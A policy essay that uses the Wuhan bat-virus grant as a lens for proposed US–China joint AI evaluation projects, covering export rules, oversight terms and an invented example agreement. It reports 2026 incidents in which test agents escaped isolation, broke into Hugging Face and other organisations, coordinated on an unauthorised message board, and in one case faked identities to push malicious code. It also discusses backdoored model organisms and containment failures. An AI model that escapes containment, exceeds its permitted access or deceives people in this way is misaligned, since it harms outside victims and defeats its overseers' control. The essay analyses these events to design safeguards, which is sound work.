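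The rule matters most to joint research proposals that involve shared infrastructure. An international computing cluster that gave Chinese companies substantial use of advanced American chips could need a licence, even if the partners meant to use it only for safety experiments. A short evaluation usually needs far less computing power than training a large model, so it may fall outside the rule. But long tests of AI agents can need a lot of computing power, and the partners would need legal advice before running them on a shared system.

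American export rules also cover knowledge, but they generally exempt published research, so scientists can discuss a public benchmark or testing protocol with Chinese colleagues. Sharing unpublished technical details may require a licence if they concern controlled technology. This could affect joint work on verification mechanisms built into chips, which Bucknall and colleagues note may require deep knowledge of the hardware. They add that academics typically have to check partners against sanctions lists and materials against the Commerce Department's list of controlled items.

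The research restrictions described earlier add to these limits. The renewed US–China science agreement offers no ready framework for official AI research, and the National Science Foundation's planned ban would apply even to research that needs no export licence.

Researchers can still do much useful testing without shared hardware. American researchers can download many leading Chinese models and test them on their own machines, as US government evaluators did with DeepSeek. Chinese researchers cannot do the same with America's closed models, and MacCarthy and Schonander want the dialogue to also address whether they should have more access. Until the governments settle that question, the legally simplest arrangement is for each country's researchers to run an agreed, published test on their own computers, using models they can already obtain, and then compare how well the test worked.

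## Where the comparison between virology and AI holds and where it fails

The Wuhan affair is a useful guide to joint AI research only where virology and AI research are alike. In both, the people responsible for a project can lose track of what is being done in similar ways. But people fear different things from AI research, and an American team that wants to test Chinese AI models needs a Chinese partner much less than EcoHealth did.

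| Point of comparison | Bat virus research in Wuhan | Joint AI evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | Scientists grew and altered viruses to see which could infect people | Testers push a model to show the most harm it could do |
| Line between defence and hazard | Disputed for more than a decade | Disputed, with no agreed definition |
| Access to the partner's site | The institute stopped answering | A Chinese laboratory or an American company could refuse |
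| Main fear | An accident at the partner's laboratory | Helping a rival build stronger AI |
| Ease of copying | Making a virus takes a laboratory and skill | Code and model files copy at almost no cost |
| Source of money | Federal grants, with audits and public records | Often companies and foundations |
| Need for a partner in China | High for the fieldwork | Low for models that anyone can download |

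### Does AI have gain-of-function research?

In *Is AI Gain-of-Function research a thing?*, a poster on an AI safety forum asked whether researchers should ever build dangerous abilities into AI systems. If they don't, nobody can test a method for detecting such abilities before it is needed. If they do, the code they post online may end up in the training data of later models. One person replied that all technological development is gain-of-function research on matter, and that the danger of the new function is what matters.

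The main weakness of the analogy is that the experiments that worry people are a small part of virology, while the main business of AI companies is making models more capable, and a more capable model can usually do more harm. In the Washington Examiner, Joe Borelli compares AI development as a whole to risky virus research, which doesn't help anyone decide which safety experiments to allow.

Grinbaum and Adomaitis (2023), in *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models*, adapted seven categories of worrying research that US biosecurity advisers had drawn up in 2007. For example, they adapted the category for work that makes a vaccine less effective to cover the tendency of language models to outpace the tools that detect fake content. They anticipated the objection that pathogens exist in nature while AI systems do not, and answered that the engineered bird flu strains described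 in 2012 did not exist in nature either. That is a good answer, but they wanted to classify research on powerful generative AI in general as dual-use research of concern, and a funder who followed them would have to review almost everything.

In *Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models*, Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues (2024) drew a narrower lesson from biology, that evaluators should concentrate on abilities that could help cause a pandemic or similarly widespread harm, deliberately or by accident. They also noted that AI researchers and policymakers had not broadly agreed on which features of a model raise the risk most. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a September 2026 review, recommends assessing risks before research begins and throughout the project, which is roughly what NIAID tried to do with its tenfold limit.

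Looking at what researchers do to a model makes it easier to draw a line. Sometimes they only give an existing model questions or tasks and score the results, without changing the model. The nearest equivalent in virology is testing a natural virus, which the 2014 funding pause mostly did not cover.

Elicitation, the search for a model's best performance, goes further. Evaluators may remove the model's safety filters, give it tools and more computing power, or train it further. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes an extreme version. Before releasing gpt-oss for anyone to download, OpenAI trained a copy to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. The altered copy still did worse than o3, one of OpenAI's closed models, and was at most slightly better at biology than other downloadable models. These results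 contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

OpenAI's experiment was literally gain-of-function research, because its researchers deliberately made a model more dangerous. It was easy to justify because outsiders could do the same thing once the model was public, and OpenAI could measure the added risk against existing models, much as NIAID compared an altered virus with its parent strain. The justification would be much weaker for an altered model that outperformed everything already available.

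Some researchers train a model to misbehave so that they can study it. They call the result a model organism, after the animals that biologists use to study disease. In *Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2023), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic argued for this work because there was hardly any strong evidence about AI systems that deceive the people training them. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) compares such models to mice with induced diseases. Its example is a model with a hidden backdoor that makes it behave harmfully only in response to a particular trigger. Researchers can then check whether their safety methods find the backdoor.

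Critics worry that a deliberately dangerous model could escape and do more damage than an ordinary one. Supporters answer that most engineered pathogens would never exist if scientists did not make them, whereas companies are already building powerful models that may be dangerous by accident. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) adds that researchers who build model organisms are usually not trying to make AI more capable. The supporters have the better argument when the model is weak or its bad behaviour is a harmless stand-in, such as deleting one particular file, but the comparison with a laboratory leak is much harder to dismiss for a frontier model.

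### The tests that caused harm in 2026

The serious incidents of 2026 came from ordinary capability tests. Nobody had set out to make the models misbehave.

OpenAI's agents were supposed to work separately in a sealed environment. In July they escaped and broke into Hugging Face, apparently looking for help with a very difficult cybersecurity test. METR (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had been communicating on an unauthorised message board. About 700 joined the attack, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents obtained a limited amount of Hugging Face's private data and took control of part of OpenAI's own research network. OpenAI (2026) reported in July that they also used four accounts on other companies' services. Hugging Face disclosed the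 intrusion on 16 July, four days before OpenAI connected it with the test.

The news led Anthropic to search the records of its own tests. On 30 July it announced in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. The models had been told they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the tests. In one case, 15 outside systems ran malicious software that a model had published. By the time of the announcement, Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything. In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January.

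The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar experience with American models. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise in July. In 10 of them, agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. One agent invented identities to pressure the maintainer of a public software project into accepting malicious code. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

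All three organisations had switched off safeguards used in the public versions of the models to find out what the models could do without them. AISI had also deliberately allowed internet access. A test that leaves a model unchanged can therefore still be dangerous if the model can reach the outside world. Virologists face a similar risk because a researcher can catch an unaltered wild virus while handling samples, although a virus doesn't search for a way out of the laboratory. Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented its incidents, but OpenAI's agents broke out of an environment designed to be isolated. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that AI laboratories can no longer guarantee containment.

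Some of the oversight failures resemble those in the Wuhan audit. At both OpenAI and Anthropic, as with EcoHealth's overdue report, evidence of a problem existed for weeks or months before the people who could act on it saw it. In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and others reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not know about the board or understand how much the agents were communicating. Anthropic did not find its January incident until August.

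### If a Chinese laboratory had been involved

AISI's test is the closest case so far to a joint accident, because a British agency was testing American companies' models and had the companies' permission to remove the filters. The response went well. AISI stopped the tests within about an hour of the alarm, and officials briefed the National Cyber Security Centre the same day, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. AISI has been investigating with Anthropic and OpenAI. Britain and the United States are also close allies, so there was little reason to suspect a deliberate attack.

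A US–China project could not count on that goodwill. If an agent in a joint test broke into an American company from a computer in Shanghai, the company would see an attack from China and would not know at first whether it was a test, a crime or a state operation. Hugging Face dealt with its intruder for days before it learned whose agents were responsible, and a few days of such uncertainty between rival governments could do a lot of damage.

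Investigators would then need the records. AI tests usually produce automatic, dated logs, which NIH lacked when it tried to work out what the Wuhan scientists had done. Anthropic widened its own search to about 481 million transcripts. But whoever owns the computers controls the logs. METR's investigators and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days on OpenAI's premises and depended on the company to share its records. They received a fuller set only after pointing out gaps. A Chinese state laboratory could refuse to share its records, as the Wuhan institute did, and an American company might well refuse to show Chinese investigators a secret model.

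Honest mistakes would also be harder to forgive in a joint laboratory with China. In July Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures than to misaligned behaviour by the models, which seemed to take real systems for simulated ones. In September it said that it had relied too heavily on the models' stated reasoning, and that the models had discounted considerable evidence that the systems were real and had acted recklessly. Anthropic had published its first account early to be open, and it was right to correct it. If a joint laboratory had made the same correction, many members of Congress would probably have called the first account a cover-up.

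Although no Chinese partner was involved, people quickly used the incidents to argue about AI in general. Members of Congress introduced an AI Kill Switch Act in the week of OpenAI's disclosure, according to *Five Things* (2026), a biosecurity newsletter. A later issue of *Five Things* (2026) reports that 15 AI safety and policy organisations wrote to Trump on 30 July calling the incident a clear warning. Borelli described the incidents as AI's own "lab leaks".

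Yet Washington and Beijing opened their AI dialogue in September. OpenAI probably helped by admitting its role within days, so the cause was not in doubt for long. The attacking agents and the main victim were also American, and Sherman (2026) noted in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* that a Chinese open-source model had helped with the defence. If the test had been a joint one, critics of cooperation would have had a foreign culprit to blame.

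### Leaks, copies and private money

In the Wuhan controversy, people feared that something dangerous would escape from the partner's laboratory. Many American sceptics of joint AI research worry more about capability leakage than about accidents. Precautions against accidents do little to prevent leakage, because a Chinese team could follow every safety rule and still learn how to build a stronger model.

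Leaked AI knowledge is also hard to contain. Someone who reads a published virus genome still needs materials, equipment and skill to make the virus, so governments can intervene before it is made. ChinaTalk recommends that the United States and China each require companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA. Using a model that is good at breaking into computers requires no such physical step.

Pannu and colleagues describe a digital precaution that achieved little. An academic group left viruses that infect humans, animals and other complex organisms out of the training data for its genetics model. But the model was open-source, and within a few weeks other scientists had trained it on such viruses.

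After the July incident, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model chiefly responsible and restricted access to it. If a partner had held a copy, OpenAI would have had to trust the partner to do the same. NIH could stop the Wuhan work it was paying for by cutting off the money, but ending a joint AI project would leave each partner with the files it had already received.

Public money also brought the Wuhan project under rules that much AI research does not have to follow. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, point out that many of the past rules on risky biology applied only to government grantees. Companies and foundations pay for much of the work on AI safety. If they funded a test, there would normally be no inspector general to investigate it, no public register of its subawards and no federal right to see the notebooks.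 Journalists could not use FOIA to obtain the partners' private emails.

If the project were privately funded, nobody could complain that taxpayers had paid for it, a charge that badly damaged EcoHealth. But outsiders would have fewer ways to discover a mistake. According to Fortune (2026), AI executives demanded more details after OpenAI's first disclosure, and the company promised a report without giving a date. It published one about a month later. Borelli wants the government to require such reports so that the public doesn't have to rely on Silicon Valley's goodwill.

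Bloomfield and colleagues also want a neutral body to enforce the rules on dangerous biological data, because funders and research institutions are not objective enough about their own projects. An AI company that pays for a test of its own model, runs it and judges the result has a sharper conflict of interest than NIAID did, because unlike NIAID it hopes to sell what is being tested.

The strongest argument for doing the virus research in China, that the bats were there, does not apply to Chinese AI models that anyone can download. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), which presents Shanghai AI Lab's July 2025 tests, covers American models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini alongside Chinese ones. ChinaTalk reports that leading Chinese models match Western ones on tests of biological knowledge that has dangerous uses, but have much weaker safeguards. That is a good reason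 for Americans to test them whether or not Beijing agrees to help.

ChinaTalk distinguishes "demonstrated" cooperation, in which each country acts separately towards a shared aim and offers evidence that it has done so, from "contingent" cooperation, in which each acts only if the other does. Evaluation suits the demonstrated kind, because two laboratories can publish results on the same models without sharing anything secret. But researchers can't learn from a downloaded model how its developers trained it, what stronger models they keep private, or what they would do after a dangerous result. A Chinese partner could help most by answering these questions, which are also the ones it would have most reason to refuse.

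### What one case can show

The disputed Wuhan grant is a single case, and people study it because it went wrong, so nobody can use it to estimate how often such projects fail. NIH issued thousands of foreign subawards in the year before it stopped them, and most attracted no public attention. The grant is also not enough to settle whether cooperation is worth the risk, since the folic acid study of the 1990s, another joint US–China health project, succeeded.

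The case is good evidence of how a joint research project can fail. Whatever its contract said, EcoHealth could not obtain the Wuhan institute's notebooks once the institute stopped answering. This is true wherever the virus came from, so the dispute over the pandemic's origin does not weaken the lesson. One example is enough to show that such a failure can happen. Whether it could happen in an AI project depends on whether the same conditions are present, chiefly a partner that holds the only records and answers to a government with a reason to withhold them.

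AISI drew the same distinction, saying that a few events under unusual conditions showed that such behaviour was possible but could not show how likely it was elsewhere.

Anthropic's experience shows that a single event can be a misleading guide to probability. In July the company was somewhat encouraged that its newest model had stopped attacking once it recognised that its target was real. When researchers later reran the model from points in the same incident, it usually continued the attack, so the first result may have been luck.

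Nobody can rerun the Wuhan grant. It also provides almost no evidence about capability leakage, because the dispute was never mainly about what Chinese virologists might learn from Americans. Evidence that joint AI research would help China build stronger models has to come from the history of AI and other strategic technologies.

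## Terms for a joint AI evaluation project

An American institute that wants to test AI models with a Chinese partner could write most of the lessons of the Wuhan grant into their agreement, but it would have to do so before the first test, while both partners still want the project and neither has a bad result to explain.

| Term | What the agreement would require | What happened in the Wuhan project |
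|---|---|---|
| Scope | A list of permitted models, tests and settings, and of forbidden work | NIAID asked about risky experiments 19 months into the funding pause |
| Reporting trigger | A number, a fixed baseline, a deadline and a named recipient | NIAID changed the baseline and never defined "immediately" |
| Classification | Reviewers who neither fund nor run the project | NIAID relied on EcoHealth's account of its own work |
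| Records | Copies to both partners as the work proceeds | EcoHealth had no copies of the notebooks |
| Public register | Every funder, partner and payment | EcoHealth entered no subawards until 2020 |
| Declared interests | Public statements, and no judging of one's own project | Daszak joined inquiries that had to consider a laboratory he had funded |
| Briefing | A meeting with legislators' staff from both parties before the start | Trump promised to end the grant when a reporter asked about it |
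| Suspension and exit | Stated grounds, time limits and rules for the records | NIH ended the grant "for convenience", which federal rules did not allow |

### What the terms have to specify

The partners should list the work they allow and require a written amendment for anything else. If they listed only forbidden work, they would soon be arguing about what counts as dangerous, as NIAID and its critics did. A short list of prohibitions is still useful as a backstop. For a first project, it could ban training a model further, removing its safeguards, testing its knowledge of weapons, and exchanging model weights, the learned numbers that make up the model.

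The list should also rule out internet access for AI agents. Anthropic's and AISI's agents both caused trouble in 2026 while they had internet access, which was accidental in Anthropic's case and deliberate in AISI's. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a safer arrangement, in which agents used imitation tools. An agent that obeyed a malicious instruction to send someone money did not send any real money. This made the test less realistic but avoided unexpected real-world effects.

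A trigger based on a test score is hard to set because scores vary by chance. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guide by Canada's AI safety institute, gives the example of a model that answers 83 out of 100 questions correctly. On a different set of similar questions, it could plausibly score anywhere from 74 to 89. A trigger just above the baseline would therefore cause frequent false alarms. The deadline should run from when the scoring software records the result, because researchers could otherwise delay it by taking as long as they like to decide whether they believe the result. Contact between an agent and any outside system should also count as a trigger, whatever the score.

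Three reviewers could classify the work, one named by each partner and a third chosen by those two. They would rule in writing on the test plan and on any result above the trigger, and work would stop if they disagreed. The reviewers need the records as well as the researchers' summaries, because with summaries alone they would be no better able to judge the work than NIAID was.

NIH now requires access to foreign partners' notebooks at least once a year, but AI tests generate logs automatically, so the partners could exchange them every day. They could also exchange a digital fingerprint of each file, a short code that would reveal any later change to the file. A partner could still leave out an embarrassing test. Bucknall and colleagues suggest joint research on verifiable audits, which would let outsiders confirm that reported results are accurate. For models that anyone can download,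 the partners can check results more simply by rerunning each other's tests.

The register should trace funding to its last recipient, because US rules let payments like USAID's to Wuhan go unreported. It should also include free computing time and model access. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) describes a project that tested OpenAI's models with free credits from OpenAI. Such help does not necessarily bias a result, but readers should know about it. ISED advises evaluators to disclose their relationship with a model's developer. Someone with a declared interest could still give evidence, but should not classify a result or investigate a failure.

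Legislators' staff should receive the agreement itself, the partners' names and a frank account of what could go wrong. A briefing does not count as approval, and someone who hears about the project may try to stop it. That is a good reason to hold the briefing early, when stopping the project would cause little disruption.

Exit terms cannot make a partner forget what it has learned, so both partners should decide what to share assuming the project could end badly the next day.

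### What AI safety institutes already do

Government institutes have run joint tests since 2024 through what is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists ten members, including the United States, Britain, the European Union, Japan, Singapore and Kenya, but not China.

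The network has published three joint exercises, from November 2024, February 2025 and July 2025. Adan and colleagues, writing in November 2026, found no later one. The United States helped lead the first exercise but did not take part in the third. It still attends the network's discussions, and the US standards agency NIST (2026) says its AI centre will use them to "advocate for U.S. interests".

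The cybersecurity half of the July 2025 exercise is the closest existing precedent for a US–China project. According to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, British, Australian and EU evaluators tested the same two open-source models on two public sets of cybersecurity tasks. They first used identical settings, with ten attempts at each task, to check that their systems were consistent. Then each team changed different settings to see what affected the scores.

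The exercise also revealed problems that a trigger would have to allow for. Faults in the simulated computers affected between 13 and 40 per cent of the tasks that the models failed. The models could still have solved those tasks another way, but the faults may have lowered their scores, and similar faults could prevent a dangerous ability from setting off a trigger. In the other half of the exercise, which covered fraud and leaks of private information, two AI models judging the agents' behaviour disagreed with human reviewers in about 23 and 28 per cent of cases. A trigger should therefore depend on tasks whose answers ordinary software can check.

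UK AISI's account of the exercise mentions no reporting trigger, outside reviewers or exit terms. Friendly governments running public tests may not need them. The evaluators also withheld the models' names, which was reasonable because they were studying methods rather than ranking products. A US–China project should name its models because outsiders could not otherwise repeat the tests. ISED's guide also recommends giving the version and settings.

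The institutes did not have equal control. Adan and colleagues found that the lead institutes ran the models in every exercise. Kenya wrote new fraud tasks for the third, but there is no record that Kenya or Canada ran a model in any exercise. Among allies this may be a sensible division of labour. In a US–China project, a partner that ran no models would have to take the other's word for the results, much as EcoHealth did with the Wuhan institute.

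### Partners and money under US rules

NSF has decided that no safeguards are sufficient for work with institutions on US restricted lists, so an agreement like this one would not make those institutions acceptable partners to NSF. The lists include hundreds of leading Chinese universities, national laboratories and other bodies, according to the Science article quoted by SEJ. But in July the Chinese medical website 丁香园 (2026) did not find Tsinghua, Peking, Fudan, Shanghai Jiao Tong or Zhejiang universities listed under their own names. An American institute would still have to check the specific laboratory and people involved, because a separate list entry could cover part of a university.

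Private funding solves only some of the legal problems. NSF's planned ban would also bar lead researchers on its grants from holding a post at a listed institution or accepting research support from one, even for a separate project, while the grant lasts. Researchers and their institutions would have to certify that they comply. *New NSF Policy on Collaborations with Restricted Entities Raises Significant Compliance Risks*, from the law firm Steptoe, warns of possible liability under the False Claims Act, which penalises false claims for government money.

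The university association AAU describes a ban on Pentagon funding for universities that do fundamental research with institutions on one of the Pentagon's lists. A professor who used a private grant to work with a listed institution could therefore put colleagues' Pentagon funding at risk. Export law is also becoming less predictable. Mayer Brown's *Fundamental Research, National Security, and the Quiet Shift Facing Universities* (2026) suggests that the government may be narrowing the exemption that lets scientists share open research with foreigners.

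The partners should also repeat their checks, since Duke University checked its Chinese partner only once and missed a later change in the partner's status. The Energy Department already reviews security risks both before and after it makes an award, according to GovCIO Media's *Federal Research Agencies Tighten Safeguards Against Foreign Interference*. The law may also change. The *Securing Innovation and Research from Adversaries Act* (2026), a pending bill that Moolenaar introduced in the House in May and that has a Senate counterpart, would stop federal research grants from supporting any research collaboration with a listed institution or a person associated with one. An agreement therefore needs a way to end lawfully and quickly without treating either partner as at fault.

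### An invented example

The institutes, figures and events in this example are invented. An American institute and a Chinese institute, neither on a restricted list, agree to test models whose weights anyone can download. Each institute runs the same tests on its own machines. They share methods, scores and logs, but no weights.

| Item | Agreed terms |
|---|---|
| Length | 12 months |
| Budget | $480,000, half raised by each institute in its own country |
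| Share for reviewers, records and the register | $80,000 |
| Tests | 200 published cybersecurity tasks, with ten attempts at each |
| Baseline | 40 per cent of attempts succeed |
| Trigger | 50 per cent, or any contact with an outside system |
| Notice | Within 48 hours, to both directors and the chair of the reviewers |
| Logs | Exchanged daily; suspension after 7 days without them, exit after 30 |

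The baseline is the score of the best open-weight model available when the institutes sign. Rerunning that model on the same 200 tasks with the same settings should change its score by only about two percentage points, so the score is very unlikely to rise from 40% to 50% by chance.

No money crosses the border, so nobody can accuse the American institute of funding a Chinese laboratory. But if one institute stops cooperating, the other cannot withhold a payment and can only stop sending its own logs.

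### A score above the trigger

In the fourth month a company releases a new model. At 10 a.m. on a Monday the Chinese institute's software records a score of 56 per cent. The staff stop testing the model. They have until 10 a.m. on Wednesday to send notice, and they send it on Tuesday. The American institute downloads the model, runs the same tasks and gets 55 per cent, so the result is probably not a mistake.

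The reviewers now have to find out whether the model got its score because it is better at breaking into computers or because it saw the published tasks and their solutions during training. The American institute has kept some similar tasks private for this purpose. If the new model does no better on those than older models did, it has probably memorised answers. If it does much better, the reviewers can tell the developer and publish the score but not the logs of successful attacks.

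The trigger has warned both institutes early and stopped further tests until someone outside the project has looked at the result. But it cannot withdraw a model that anyone can already download, and a score of 56 per cent on practice tasks does not prove that the model could break into a well-defended company.

The Chinese institute could also have withheld the score. That would have gained it little, because the American institute could have run the model itself and found the same score. If the Chinese model had been private, the Americans could not have run it, and the trigger would have depended entirely on the Chinese institute's honesty.

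### A partner stops sending logs

Suppose that in the seventh month the Chinese institute's logs stop arriving and its staff do not answer messages. After seven days, the American institute stops sending its own logs and tells the reviewers. After 30 days, the agreement ends. The missing logs are sufficient grounds for both steps, so nobody has to prove bad faith or decide whether the Chinese staff are under orders.

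The American institute still has six months of its partner's logs and can rerun any of the tests. EcoHealth had no such logs and could not rerun the experiments when the Wuhan institute stopped responding. The final report can include every result for which both institutes hold the logs and list the missing results.

The agreement gives the American institute no way to find out why the logs stopped or what the Chinese institute did afterwards. If an agent had escaped from the Chinese machines on the first day without logs, the Americans might learn about it only from the victim. Daily logs limit how much the American institute can lose, but they do not give anyone the right to enter a laboratory in China.

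### A hostile press report

A month later a newspaper reports that the American institute "helped China train AI hackers" with public money. A member of Congress calls for an investigation.

The institute can answer the factual claims the same day. The public register lists no government grants and no payments to China. The signed scope forbids training models and exchanging weights, and the logs show no instance of either. The reviewers' written decisions record who approved the tests and why. Staff who attended the briefing already know the partner's name, so the newspaper cannot present it to them as a secret.

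These answers would not end all of the criticism. The American institute did work with a Chinese institute on tests of computer hacking, and the Chinese staff probably learned something about running them. A critic who thinks any such exchange is wrong will not change their mind after reading a register. The missing logs would strengthen the criticism, because the American institute could not say what its partner had been doing for the past month.

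It would be a mistake for the institute to respond by moving its discussions to private accounts, as Morens and Daszak did.

### Sharing records without sharing secrets

Several of these terms require openness, but some results from AI tests could help criminals or a rival. ISED's approach is to be open by default and withhold sensitive details depending on the reader. The public gets enough information to understand a result, while trusted bodies, such as members of the institutes' network, can receive more. Developers may need full details of a weakness to fix it.

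China's absence from the network makes this advice harder to apply. An American institute should assume that anything it gives a Chinese partner could reach the Chinese government, and should share only what it would be willing to publish. This rule removes most of the conflict between openness and secrecy, but it excludes many of the tests governments care about most, such as those of whether a model could help someone make biological weapons.

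Even allies do not share everything. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, argues that the British and American institutes should share some kinds of information with the network, withhold others and decide the rest case by case.

Daily logs are the hardest records to share, because a log of a successful attack also shows how to repeat it. The partners could exchange cryptographic hashes of these logs immediately and give the full files only to the reviewers. In a later dispute, the reviewers could use the hashes to check whether anyone had changed the files. Both sides would have to trust the reviewers' security, and the third reviewer might be hard to choose.

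Evaluators also need to keep their test questions secret, because a developer who sees them can train a model to pass the test. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that current methods for outside testing protect evaluators' information especially poorly. Bucknall and colleagues mention early experiments with secure systems that keep test data private. Until such systems are ready, each institute can hold back some questions, but its partner then cannot check the scores on them.

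### The cost of the rules and China's likely objections

In the invented project, oversight costs $80,000, a sixth of the budget. That seems reasonable for a year of cybersecurity tests, but it would exceed the entire budget of a $60,000 study. McKenzie reported that research groups already worry that NSF's proposed restrictions could complicate universities' compliance work.

The partners should therefore match the rules to the risk. A study of how well models answer medical questions in Chinese and English could do without a trigger or a panel. It would still need a register, declared interests and shared records, which take little effort and would have saved EcoHealth a lot of trouble. For riskier work, the partners could begin with a short pilot. The French evaluation institute similarly recommends starting with light tests when resources are limited.

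China might also refuse to share records on equal terms. The Chinese institute may need permission to send data abroad, and its government may not want Americans to hold detailed logs from a state laboratory. China could also fairly object to such close supervision when Washington might ban the project at any time. *NSF's China Entity Ban Risks Undermining Scientific Collaboration* (2026), published in the state-run Science and Technology Daily, already puts the "national security" justification for NSF's ban in quotation marks.

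The best answer to this is to give both institutes the same duties. The American institute would have to deposit its own logs in China every day and accept the same deadlines. Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant in a joint test have direct access to the models and lead at least part of the work. If the Chinese institute still refused to share logs, the American institute should not accept summaries instead, because it would be vouching for work it could not check.

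The most serious objection to these terms is that they might not help in a political fight. NIH terminated EcoHealth's grant over an unproven allegation, and better paperwork probably wouldn't have prevented that. It might have helped in 2024, when EcoHealth's late reporting and poor monitoring left even sympathetic Democrats with little to defend. Good records probably won't win over committed opponents, but they let others defend a project without excusing its conduct.

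### Separate tests as the alternative

The two institutes could avoid most of these problems by working separately. Each would choose public-weight models, run its own tests and publish the results, so neither would depend on the other to send logs or keep to an agreement. An American team that only reads a Chinese team's published work is also much less likely to violate a ban on collaboration.

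Separate tests are hard to compare because small changes in method can alter scores a great deal, as the institutes' network found in its earlier exercises. Not all changes have this effect. In July 2025, doubling the amount of text that an agent could use on a task produced almost no extra successes, but one of the two models became less accurate when the evaluators made its output more random. If an American team published a score of 40 per cent for a model and a Chinese team published 56, readers could not tell whether the difference came from a setting, a fault in the simulated computers or a real discovery, and each government might believe its own scientists.

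Both teams could reduce this problem by following a public protocol. The institutes' network completed its first guidance on good practice in 2026, and UK AISI says the guidance covers how to make evaluations comparable and what logs to keep. Chinese researchers can use it without joining the network. If each team also published its settings and the harmless parts of its logs, outsiders could investigate many disagreements.

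A joint project would add the 48-hour notice, the right to see the other side's logs, and personal contacts that might help in an emergency. RAND favours such contacts and notes that several Chinese institutions do work similar to that of an AI safety institute, although China has no official national one. But scientists can also form these contacts at conferences and in Track II dialogues. The notice is of little use for models that both sides can download, and when only one side can see a model, the other will find the notice hard to trust.

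Separate testing under a shared public protocol is therefore the better way to start. A joint agreement makes more sense when the published results for a model conflict and neither team can explain why. The two institutes could then exchange logs for that model only and stop when they find the cause.
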